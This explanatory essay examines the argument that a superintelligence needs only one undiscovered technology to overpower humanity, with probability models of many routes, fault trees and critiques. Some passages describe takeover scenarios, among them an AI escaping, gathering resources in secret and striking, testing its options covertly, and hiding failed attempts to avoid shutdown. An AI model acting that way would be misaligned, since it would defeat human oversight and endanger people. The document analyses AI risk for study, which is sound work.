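# Unknown technologies and the argument that a superintelligent AI needs only one that works

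## What is being claimed, and where does the idea come from?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science and engineering. Writers on AI risk give several reasons to think such a system could overpower humanity, and one involves technology that nobody has invented yet. Human science has probably missed some powerful technologies that the laws of physics allow, and a superintelligence could find some of them. It would need only one discovery that let it overpower humanity, so it would hardly matter if everything else it tried failed.

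People who reason this way do not specify which technology the AI would discover. They give examples, usually molecular nanotechnology (proposed machinery that builds objects by placing molecules or atoms precisely), but only as illustrations, so a critic who shows that one could not work has ruled out one possibility among an unknown number. Supporters think it is realistic to leave the technology unspecified, since nobody in 1850 could have listed the inventions of the next hundred years. Critics distrust any argument that its supporters could still maintain after every example had been refuted.

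The argument's best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Much of the argument's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The physicist Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) defends a different version, in which the danger comes from the power that new knowledge gives its users, whether they are humans or machines.

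The argument is only about whether a superintelligence could overpower people. Whether it would want to is a separate dispute about the goals that AI systems acquire in training. Someone could accept everything below about technology and still expect the AI to be friendly.

### The argument in four steps

Call any particular technology or method by which an AI might gain decisive power a *route*. The argument then has four steps.

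1. *Existence*: powerful technologies that nobody has discovered are possible.
2. *Discovery*: a superintelligence can find one.
3. *Use*: it can build and deploy what it found with the means it has, such as computers, money and people willing to do work for it.
4. *Sufficiency*: the effect is decisive.

A single route has to pass all four steps. In logical notation, the claim is $\exists r\,[E(r) \wedge D(r) \wedge U(r) \wedge S(r)]$, meaning that there is some route $r$ that exists, that the AI can discover, that it can use, and that suffices. This is stronger than saying that each step holds for some route, possibly a different one each time. Suppose a superintelligence invents a much better battery, which it can build but can't use to defeat humanity, while nature also permits an overwhelming weapon that would take a factory the size of a continent to make. Each step is then true of at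 least one of these technologies, but neither passes all four, so neither threatens humanity. Evidence for the argument tends to support one step at a time, with a different technology as the example each time, so it is worth checking whether any one technology passes all four.

However, someone can have good reason to believe that an $r$ exists without being able to identify one. Mathematicians sometimes prove that a number with a certain property exists without producing it. Ruling out candidates one by one may therefore weaken the claim, but does not refute it. To refute it, a sceptic needs a reason that applies to all the routes together, such as a limit on what any mind could work out without experiments.

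Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms human thinking in "virtually all domains of interest", which excludes chess programs. His definition covers only thinking. Nielsen assumes systems that outperform humans at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world, so he already assumes part of the Use step. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) imagine arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or any amount of computing power and memory, within the laws of physics. That is a sensible choice for sceptics, because any limit on such a being also applies to less capable ones.

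Proponents have a stronger case with a modest definition of superintelligence. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from hardware that already exists. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Even if each neural spike took a thousand sequential transistor operations to reproduce, human-like thought could still run 10,000 times faster than it does in a brain. They add that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, and cite the Spanish conquistadors. The arithmetic applies to the speed of thought, not to the speed of physical processes such as chemical reactions.

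"Decisive" comes from Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage*, by which he means a level of technology and other strengths that would let whoever had it dominate the whole world. The level required depends on the era. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that could have won the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Domination also requires more than destruction, so an AI could wipe out humanity without having a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense if it perished in the same attack.

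The bar is hard to apply even to a real weapon whose history is known. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject. One participant proposed the Manhattan Project as the standard example, arguing that the United States could have dominated the world by using its first few atomic bombs on Soviet cities and quickly building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

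### The air conditioner

Suppose somebody in the tenth century had to guess how people a thousand years later would cool their houses. They would understand the problem and might offer good solutions, such as building somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room. They would not think of an air conditioner and, more importantly for the argument, would not recognise one as a solution even if they had the exact blueprint. An air conditioner heats a gas by compressing it and releases that heat outdoors. It then lets the fluid expand, which makes it cold enough to draw heat out of the room. An observer who does not know that pressure and temperature are connected, or that electricity can drive a motor, would see a closed loop of pipe attached to a box and have no reason to expect cold air from it.

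Yudkowsky and others who write about AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend) say that an agent has *strong uncontainability* relative to an observer if it has strategies that the observer would not expect to work even if shown them, because they depend on facts the observer doesn't know. In this example, the observers are people in the tenth century.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on a website that Yudkowsky helped to found, distinguishes this from mere unpredictability, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Nobody could predict Deep Blue's moves, since anyone able to do so could have played at least as well as it did. But its opponents knew every rule of chess, and a strong player could follow a winning line once it was on the board. In tic-tac-toe, even unpredictability does no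 harm, because a human who knows the basic strategies can always force a draw. The tenth-century observer is worse off than the chess player because the observer doesn't know all the rules.

The example supports the modest conclusion that a person's failure to see how a design could work is weak evidence against it when that person lacks the relevant facts. It gives no reason to think that a working design is waiting to be found. The same observer would have been just as baffled by the blueprint of a worthless machine, and would have been right to expect nothing from it, so the observer's disbelief doesn't help distinguish good designs from bad ones.

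The example also leaves out how people learned the missing facts. The laws that connect pressure, heat and work came from roughly two centuries of measurement, and it isn't obvious that a brilliant recluse in the tenth century could have worked them out by thought alone. The air conditioner therefore supports Existence more strongly than Discovery.

The remaining question is whether humans today know as little, compared with a superintelligence, as people in the tenth century knew compared with people in the twentieth. One reason to think so is that every earlier generation that believed it knew all of nature's workings was wrong, and it would be odd if ours were the first to be right. One reason to doubt it is that the tenth century had nothing like modern chemistry, whose rules chemists have measured very precisely and can trace to the behaviour of molecules. Nobody needs to worry that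 a very clever agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. An agent may therefore be strongly uncontainable in one domain and not in another.

Yudkowsky himself applies the example mainly to the human mind, which people understand poorly. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, he moves the observer to the thirteenth century and compares the air conditioner with attacks on human minds. Minds are subject to optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis. He expects a superintelligence to defeat its human operators by means they would not understand even after seeing the strategy.

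### Three senses of "physically implausible"

Critics often call the technologies in this debate physically implausible. The phrase can express any of three objections, and they differ greatly in strength.

A technology may be *forbidden by a well-tested law*. The standard example is a perpetual-motion machine, which would violate the conservation of energy no matter how intelligent its designer is.

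A technology may *depend on unknown physics*, meaning it would work only if nature contains some force, particle or effect that nobody has observed. The known laws of physics neither predict such a thing nor clearly rule it out. The lack of evidence that an objector points to is a fair reason to give the technology a low probability, but a poor reason to be certain it won't work.

A technology may also be *permitted by known law but thought unworkable*, for example because it seems too fragile or too hard to assemble. Experts have been wrong in such engineering judgements. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, told President Truman that he spoke as an expert in explosives and that the atomic bomb "will never go off". Physics journals had already published the law that made the bomb possible.

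Surprises of this last kind do not need new fundamental physics. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) begins with Castle Bravo, the American thermonuclear test of 1954. Its designers had the basic laws right, but they wrongly counted part of the fuel as inert, and the test yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 they expected.

The air conditioner example is persuasive partly because it blurs the distinction between unknown fundamental physics and unknown regularities that existing fundamental law already permits. An air conditioner depends on physics that was unknown to the tenth-century observer. A technology equally unfamiliar to us might depend only on an unknown regularity in chemistry or in the psychology of persuasion. One can believe that many such regularities remain while doubting that any new force of nature will turn up at energies an engineer could use.

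None of the main proponents' arguments needs a technology that a well-tested law forbids. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, the part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* closest to this argument, Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their historical claim to feats "known to be permitted by the laws of physics". Their overview page, *Resources for Chapter 6*, lists the complaint about "impossible sci-fi technology" among the objections that the book answers. Nielsen expects superintelligent systems to seem "near-magical" even though he grants that they will remain subject to physics, chemistry, economics and computational complexity. Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage specifies the effect and leaves the means open.

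Only the most general form of the case for strong uncontainability relies on unknown physics. In that form, the errors of past centuries are taken as evidence that present-day fundamental theory also contains errors. A proponent can drop it without weakening the case much.

### How the idea developed

Early versions of the argument relied on a single technology. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter on AI for the Oxford University Press collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, treated an AI with molecular nanotechnology as able to solve practically any problem that could be solved by moving atoms or thinking creatively.

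This emphasis made some sympathetic readers uneasy. *For FAI*, a forum post by someone who had done a little materials science, questioned whether nanotechnology was the best example to lead with, and said that the talk of easy atomic construction set off "every crackpot alarm I have". The post granted that a smarter-than-human AI would be very hard to control, and questioned only why this one possible future got so much attention. A commenter gave what became the usual answer, that the AI would have many options, so at least one of them would probably work. Philosophers call this a disjunctive argument, an argument that an outcome is likely because any one of several things would bring it about.

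Bostrom's book made that form of the argument easier to state by giving the outcome a name, "decisive strategic advantage." A writer could then argue about whether any technology would produce that outcome without specifying which one.

By 2022 Yudkowsky was presenting nanotechnology as a minimum for what a superintelligence could do. In *AGI Ruin* he explains that he uses it because detailed analysis exists of what looks physically attainable. He considers these "lower bounds" enough to make his point, since whatever a superintelligence really did would be at least as effective. He also argues that a powerful AI searches parts of the space of options that humans do not, and that any plan that could transform the world, if humans cannot already carry it out, must rely on facts they do not have. He concludes that humans could not check such a plan for safety by reading it. Chemists and engineers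 can dispute the claim about nanotechnology because it concerns one describable technology. Refuting it would not refute the claim about unforeseen options, which gives them much less to examine.

The best summary of the idea is a sentence in the supplement to the 2025 book: "Even if a thousand paths to building something fail, it only takes one success". People apply it more broadly than Yudkowsky and Soares do in that passage, where they are discussing a 1998 paper design for an artificial red blood cell. Its designer calculated that the cell would deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit volume as a natural one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the design might well fail, but argue that its failure would not show that *no* artificial cell could do far better than blood, just as the many failed flying machines of earlier centuries did not show that flight was impossible.

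So the thousand paths are different designs for one feat that physics is known to allow. The argument about takeover also needs there to be different possible feats, any of which would defeat humanity. The history of aviation supports the reasoning about designs fairly well, but it provides little evidence about the reasoning across feats, since nobody has ever used an invention to gain complete control of the world.

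In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the technologies in their closing story speculative. They write that which technologies a superintelligence would unlock is "difficult to call", but that it is "an easier call" to predict that its technology would run close to physical limits.

They think the most likely result of building a superintelligence is that it works out something at least as powerful as nanotechnology "and then humanity just loses". But they describe this guess as not critical to the book's argument. In the takeover story in the book's second part, they deliberately give the AI no general ability to build things atom by atom, because they think humanity would lose even if the AI lacked it. Refuting the argument from undiscovered technology would therefore not refute their main case, and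 a reader who finds that argument convincing would still have to decide about the rest of the book.

Nielsen's version is more tentative. He takes up Bostrom's question of whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that would cause worldwide destruction, and says that nobody knows of one. He compares the subject today with climate science in the early twentieth century, when leading scientists reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different toy models. Climate science eventually got detailed physical models, but Nielsen doubts that this subject fully can, because a superintelligence might act "in some decisive way that we intrinsically can't predict in advance".

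### The main replies

Most sceptics dispute a particular step of the argument. Heninger and Johnson, writing for the research group AI Impacts, address the Discovery step by questioning the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. The biology blog post *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence* challenges the Use step, arguing that even an agent that knew everything could not do everything it could imagine.

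The alignment researcher Paul Christiano addressed Sufficiency in the 2014 discussion that KatjaGrace opened. He agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He noted that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became a thousand times more productive.

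A more sweeping reply is that nobody can test the argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) bring this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three are the founders of Mechanize, an AI company, and they open by noting that critics say their own work endangers the world. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent systems but none about earlier ones, though they do not demand an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence.

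Barnett and colleagues write mainly about the motives of AI systems and say little about undiscovered technology. Their charge also applies, however, to any claim about a route that its defenders decline to name, because the failure of any one candidate is at most weak evidence against the claim. The charge has less force against the Discovery step. If great intelligence does find workable things that human experts missed, then AI systems well short of superintelligence should already have begun to do so, and anyone can examine what they have found.

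## If there are many routes, does it follow that one will probably succeed?

An AI that needs only one route to work may still be unlikely to succeed. Its chances depend on how many routes there are, how likely each is to work, and whether they tend to fail for the same reasons.

Suppose there are $N$ routes, and each has probability $p$ of passing all four steps of the argument, from Existence to Sufficiency. Each route then fails with probability $1-p$. If the routes are independent, so that learning whether one works tells us nothing about the others, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance that at least one works is whatever remains:

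$$P(\text{at least one works}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If 100 independent routes each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. With 69 routes, it is about 50%. A critic could therefore be right that each route would almost certainly fail, and still be wrong to conclude that they would probably all fail.

The result depends just as heavily on $p$. If each of the 100 routes has a 0.01% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is only about 1%. Someone who calls a technology "very unlikely" to work could have either figure in mind, and choosing between them is hard when nobody has described the technology.

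### What the routes have in common

The 63% figure also assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that most current models of AI risk assume their parameters are independent. They consider this "rarely justified", because an AI that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at the others. Modelling the connections properly is laborious, since five parameters form 10 pairs, ten form 45, and a hundred routes would form 4,950.

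A *common cause of failure* is a single fact that, if true, would make many or all routes fail together. Suppose every route works only if some condition holds, for example that an AI can design new machinery without years of experiments. Let $q$ be the probability of that condition. Then

$$P(\text{at least one works}) = q \times P(\text{at least one works} \mid \text{condition holds}) \le q$$

If $q$ is 20%, and each of the 100 routes has a 1% chance of working when the condition holds, the chance that at least one works falls from 63% to about 13%. Adding more routes cannot raise it above 20%. The original 1% might instead be an overall figure that already allows for the condition being false. Each route would then have a 5% chance when the condition holds, and 100 of them would bring the total to almost 20%, still below the limit.

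Routes can also be connected without any single condition that all of them need. Suppose $p$ is the same for every route but nobody knows its value. Perhaps decisive technologies are fairly common, or perhaps there are hardly any. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1 with a Beta distribution. The one called Beta(0.1, 9.9) has a mean of 1%, the same as before, but it puts half of the probability on values of $p$ below about 1 in 16,000, and leaves about one chance in forty that $p$ exceeds 10%. Averaging over all the possible values gives

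$$P(\text{at least one works}) = 1-\prod_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{9.9+k}{10+k}$$

For 100 routes, the chance that at least one works is about 22%. The average number of working routes is still one, as in the independent case, but the successes now come in clusters. Usually no route works, and when any do, between four and five work on average.

Each fraction in the product is the chance that the next route fails, given that $k$ routes have already failed. The first route has a 1% chance of working. After ten failures the next one has a 0.5% chance, and after ninety failures 0.1%, because every failure is evidence that $p$ is low. This bears on the complaint that critics achieve nothing by refuting examples. A proof that molecular nanotechnology cannot work would make all the other routes somewhat less likely to work if they share an unknown $p$, but would leave their chances unchanged if the routes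 were independent.

The table shows how the total grows with the number of routes under each assumption.

| Number of routes | Independent, 1% each | All need a condition with a 20% chance | Shared unknown $p$, mean 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 13% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 20% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 20% | 50% |

Dependence between routes can also raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks, including takeover by an AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse, and a war to stop a rival from getting advanced AI first. Rejecting one, they argue, gives little reason to reject the others. In a footnote, they acknowledge the possible objection that all these risks depend on large increases in AI capability, but they accept that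 assumption because their opponents do too. They add that the risks may even be *anti*-correlated, since learning that AI takeover is unrealistic may make misuse more likely.

If two technological routes relied on rival theories of which only one can be true, the failure of one would make the other more likely to work. In the extreme case where no two routes could both work, their probabilities would add up, and 100 routes at 1% each would make success certain. If they all succeeded or failed together, the chance that at least one works would be 1%. The overall chance from 100 such routes could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on how their outcomes are related.

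### The steps within each route

A route's chance of success is the product of the chances of its steps. If we split the Use step into building a technology and deploying it, each route has five steps. If each step has a 50% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded, a route has a chance of $0.5^5$, or about 3%. With a hundred independent routes, the chance that at least one works would be 96%. If each step has a 10% chance instead, each route's chance falls to 1 in 100,000, and the chance that at least one of the hundred works falls to 0.1%.

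Some of these steps may be the same for every route. Suppose two of the five are, perhaps because every route needs the AI to learn physical facts quickly and to get things built without anyone stopping it. There is a 25% chance that both shared steps succeed. If they do, at least one of the hundred routes will almost certainly get past the other three steps. The chance that at least one route works is therefore about 25% instead of 96%, even though each route still has a 3% chance.

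Some writers on AI risk distrust multiplying steps like this. Yudkowsky coined the term *multiple-stage fallacy* for listing many stages that an outcome supposedly requires, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying these into a tiny one. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets gave him 75%.

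*Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an account of the idea, identifies several mistakes. The correct rule uses conditional probabilities:

$$P(A \wedge B \wedge C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A \wedge B)$$

The last factor is the chance of $C$ given that $A$ and $B$ have already happened. If Trump had won four stages, he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought. People find it hard to revise their beliefs that far for a success they have only imagined. They also tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the range, and multiplying enough of them together makes almost anything look improbable. Some stages also turn out to be optional. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the expected sixth stage, a convention fight, never happened.

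A sceptic can easily make these mistakes about undiscovered technology. An estimate of the chance that an AI could build and use its discovery should assume that the AI has just found something all of human science missed. Such an AI is probably good at engineering too, so the estimate should be higher than for a superintelligence we know nothing else about.

Yudkowsky recommends giving up this style of reasoning, which seems excessive. His other example was Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replies in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up. He defends the method as a way to make oneself think through each step when there is little else to go on. A commenter on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a fictional dialogue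 about AI risk, jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the product rule is false. The rule is a theorem, and the errors come from treating optional stages as necessary and from failing to estimate each stage's probability properly given that the earlier stages succeeded.

The dialogue itself applies this criticism to arguments for AI catastrophe. One character says that two dozen things will change when AI systems become stronger than humans, and that people can't get them all right on the first try. The other replies with the example of a proposition whose true probability is 90%. If someone splits it into 24 steps and assigns each a probability of 95%, the product is only 29%. To get 90%, they would have to assign each step 99.6%, which most people would feel uncomfortable doing.

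### The mirror image

The same bias can inflate a disjunctive argument. Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the case for AI catastrophe into six premises. Soares criticises it in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, observing that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each of $n$ steps a probability of about 50%. If all the steps are necessary, the answer drifts towards $1/2^n$, which is 1/64 for six steps. If any one of them is enough, it drifts towards $(2^n-1)/2^n$, which is 63/64. In both cases the answer comes mostly from the form of the argument.

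Soares found the effect in his own estimates. His quick estimates for Carlsmith's three-premise version of the argument implied a 77% chance of catastrophe, while his estimates for the six-premise version implied 69%.

Carlsmith replied that some arguments do require several things to happen. Nobody should object to multiplying probabilities for the prediction that you will win the lottery and then be hit by lightning while a shark eats you. When a hidden factor connects the premises, he recommends making that factor a separate premise. The calculation with $q$ above does this. It starts from the probability that an AI could develop any of a hundred technologies without long experiments, instead of from a separate guess for each one.

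*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a short forum post, notes that people seldom write down a sum over many possibilities. They tend to say that the case for something "is disjunctive", which leaves any overestimate implicit. The post adds that a disjunctive argument is faulty in this way only if the estimates for its parts are too high. If the right figure for each route is 0.01%, an estimate of 1% is a hundred times too high, even though it looks like a concession to the sceptic.

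### Soares's disjunctive case

Soares makes a separate disjunctive argument that is easy to confuse with the claim about technologies. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), posted under the name So8res, he puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI in our lifetimes at over 90%. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) He reasons that many things must all go right for us to survive, so any one failure is enough for ruin. For example, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment in time, and the organisations that first build AGI must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones and keep the technology from leaking.

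He raises the objection that he is committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and admits that the parts of his case are correlated. If humanity were competent enough to solve one of these problems, it would be more likely to solve the rest. Survival is therefore more likely than multiplying the separate chances would suggest. He accepts that listing more problems cannot lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

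Whether the chances of success are independent can make a large difference. If humanity had to complete ten tasks to survive, and had an independent 50% chance of completing each, it would survive about 0.1% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to complete each task with 95% reliability, its chance of survival is at least 6%.

Soares replies that the shared factor is in bad shape. He cites the American government's response to COVID-19, including a ban on private testing, and sees little sign that institutions would handle AI better. So he agrees that one factor largely determines the outcome, and he defends his pessimism with evidence about that factor. Proponents of the technological argument would likewise need evidence about whatever their routes have in common.

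The items on his list are tasks for humanity, not technologies that an AI might find, and someone could accept the whole list while doubting that a misaligned AI could defeat everyone. A commenter called titotal complained that Soares treated the AI's victory as almost certain without stating it as a premise.

The claim about technologies appears in Soares's exchange with Carlsmith. According to a summary of his replies, Soares thinks unlimited hacking ability, nanotechnology, biotechnology, directly hacking human minds and unknown exploits in physics are "easily sufficient to carry the argument". Carlsmith was less sure and found it harder to tell a convincing story of takeover without nanotechnology or biotechnology, although he thought "things we can't think of right now" were plausibly the biggest category.

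Soares also says that the bottleneck on a decisive strategic advantage is very likely high-quality thinking. If he is right, a superintelligence makes every item on his list more feasible, but most of them become harder together if the bottleneck is instead experiments or manufacturing. Hacking is a partial exception, since an AI can test an attack on software without building anything physical. The routes on a list that mixes hacking with biotechnology are therefore less likely to all fail for the same reason than those on a longer list of only new materials and machines.

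### Scenarios and fault trees

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) tried to set out the whole range of dangerous outcomes. He was answering critics who said that an AI catastrophe would require a long series of events. He argued that there are several pathways, any of which could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so blocking one would not make AI safe.

His later chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, classifies the possibilities by factors such as how the AI becomes capable, how it gains autonomy and how many AIs are involved. Sotala's summary, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), lists biological warfare, cyberwarfare, social manipulation and "something else" as crucial capabilities. An AI with just one of them might be dangerous without being superintelligent. He combines the categories into example scenarios.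 In "the classic takeover", a single AI redesigns itself, escapes, gathers resources in secret and strikes. In "the gradual takeover", companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because it is profitable, until the systems make them all.

Each scenario still requires one entry from every category to hold together. The gradual takeover could happen even if there were no decisive technologies left to discover, which makes Sotala's case for AI risk more robust but doesn't support the argument from undiscovered technology. Some of his scenarios also involve only what he calls a "major strategic advantage", which falls short of a decisive one but is enough to cause a catastrophe with at least ten million deaths.

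Engineers often combine "and" with "or" in a *fault tree*, which starts from a disaster and works down to its causes through logical gates. Everything beneath an AND gate must happen, while any one thing beneath an OR gate is enough. According to Jackson and colleagues, fault trees were first used on a large scale in a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent. Six conditions must all hold:

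1. superintelligence of this kind is possible
2. humans create the AI that starts the process
3. containment fails
4. human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail
5. the AI does not make its own goals safe
6. nothing deters it from acting on them

The tree has OR gates further down. For example, the starting AI could have a new design or copy a human brain, and copying a brain requires three steps. The tree also has catch-all entries, such as "other seed AI", for anything the two authors had not thought of.

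Barrett and Baum wrote "AND/OR?" where they did not know which gate to draw. One such gate joins four kinds of failure in safety measures that designers might build into the AI. If any one measure is enough to keep the AI's goals safe, the gate is an AND, because catastrophe requires all four to fail. If safety needs all four measures, it is an OR, because a single failure is enough. Suppose each measure fails half the time, independently. The chance that safety fails overall is then 6% with an AND gate and 94% with an OR gate. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities of their own because they considered many of the values highly uncertain.

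Their tree leaves out the question disputed here. Once containment fails, the superintelligence has a decisive strategic advantage by definition, and no branch shows which technology provides it. The argument from undiscovered technology would need an OR gate with a branch for each route. Each branch would have an AND gate over the steps specific to that route, and the steps that all routes share would go above the OR gate. The earlier example with two shared steps, which gave 25%, is a small tree of this kind.

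### When a failure ends the attempts

The argument so far assumes that each route can be tried regardless of what happens to the others. This assumption is reasonable for research, where a design that fails in a simulation uses up some computing time. It is less reasonable for an attempt to overpower humanity, because people who survive a failed attack may shut the AI down.

Suppose the AI makes one attempt after another. Each has a probability $s$ of succeeding and a separate probability $e$ of ending all further attempts, and otherwise the AI tries again. With unlimited routes, the chance that it eventually succeeds is

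$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-s-e)^k\,s = \frac{s}{s+e}$$

If $s$ is 1% and $e$ is 5%, the AI's chance of eventually succeeding is about 17%. Without the risk of being stopped, unlimited attempts would make success certain. The chance depends only on the ratio of $s$ to $e$, so if the AI could hide its failures well enough to lower $e$ to 0.5%, it would succeed about 67% of the time.

A superintelligence would presumably not try its options in random order. It could test them in secret as much as possible and attack only when it trusted one, and then $s$ would be far above 1%. But an AI may not be able to wait. In Sotala's scenario "the wars of the desperate AIs", many AI systems attack early despite poor odds, because each reasons that a more capable rival might act first. They do catastrophic damage before society contains them.

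### How confident can either side be?

The probability that at least one route works cannot exceed the probability of a condition that all the routes need. Anyone who is 90% confident that some route would work must therefore be at least 90% confident that no common cause blocks them all. Listing more technologies does not justify that confidence.

Sceptics also have something to prove. As *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes, a disjunction is at least as probable as each of its parts, so a single route that is likely to work is enough to refute them. The probability that at least one route works also can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, however the routes are connected. To argue that it is below 1%, a sceptic can either establish with 99% confidence that a common cause would make every route fail or show that the probabilities of all the routes, including those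 nobody has named, add up to less than 1%.

None of this supplies values for $p$, $q$ or $e$, and even $N$ is hard to define. A list of 100 routes might consist of ten technologies with ten variants each. If the variants of each technology all succeed or fail together, there are only ten routes, and at 1% each the chance that at least one works is about 10% instead of 63%. Two designs count as one route if they would fail for the same reason, which is a question for chemists and engineers. Nobody can compare designs for technologies that haven't been described, so any estimate of how many exist has to rest on indirect evidence, such as how often scientists have discovered something powerful that nobody expected.

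## How many powerful technologies are still undiscovered?

Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink, better metalworking and a wine press. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) gives it as an example of how inventors make new things from old ones. If most inventions are like this, we can judge how much remains to be discovered by counting the combinations nobody has tried. There are a great many, which is one reason to believe the Existence step, the claim that powerful undiscovered technologies are possible.

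### Combinations of known parts

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a theory of economic growth in which researchers combine existing ideas, and a combination that works becomes a new idea that they can combine with others. He compares the process to an agricultural research station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones.

Researchers with $N$ ideas can combine them into $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article about forecasting technology over very long periods, works through an example with 100 ideas. They form 4,950 pairs, and if 1% of those are useful, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The next round starts with 149 ideas, which form 6,076 pairs that nobody has tested. If we round down each time, the stock of ideas then grows to 209, 316, 596, 1,871 and 17,591, so growth looks fairly steady for several rounds and then speeds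 up dramatically.

Suppose that testing a pair costs a million dollars. If the United States had spent its entire 2020 output of $21 trillion on these tests, it could have tested 21 million pairs in a year. That would cover the roughly 1.6 million untested pairs among 1,871 ideas, but not the 153 million among 17,591 ideas. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to generate new ideas than by their ability to turn an abundance of possible ones into something usable.

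Inventions can also have more than two parts. If a recipe can include or leave out each of $N$ ingredients, there are $2^N$ recipes. With 266 ingredients, that is about $10^{80}$, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. For comparison, the US patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 detailed categories. Only a few places have done much of the searching. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) compiles a history of innovations from Wikipedia articles and finds that a single continent or a few countries produced over half of them through much of history. Wikipedia's coverage is uneven, so the true concentration may be lower.

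Patent records confirm that inventors mostly recombine existing technologies. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) studied American patents from 1790 to 2010. They found that new building blocks had become much rarer, but inventors still had a practically infinite number of combinations to draw on. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, found a similar pattern in anti-allergy drugs by breaking each molecule down into its functional groups, the clusters of atoms that govern its properties. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs recombined groups from earlier drugs, and only 13% introduced a new group. Drugs with a new group were becoming rarer, but among drugs that reached clinical trials, they drew a larger response from the stock market and more citations from later patents.

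Most combinations are not available straight away. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term *adjacent possible* for the things one step away from what already exists. WSJ's *The Adjacent Possible* (2010) gives the example of the early Earth, where the adjacent possible contained every molecule that could form directly in the primordial soup, but no sunflowers, mosquitoes or brains.

Kauffman and three co-authors (Koppl, Devereaux et al., 2018) think the Industrial Revolution was inevitable. In their model, people have been combining and modifying goods for at least 200,000 years, and this process was certain to produce a very long period of slow change followed by a sudden takeoff. Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, criticises the theory and emphasises breakthrough inventors and entrepreneurs. Which view is right affects how much a superintelligence could reach. If each step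 requires working versions of the things before it, an AI that wanted a technology ten steps away would have to build nine others first, and people might notice. If it could work out the intermediate steps without building them, it could reach much more.

### Chicken ice cream

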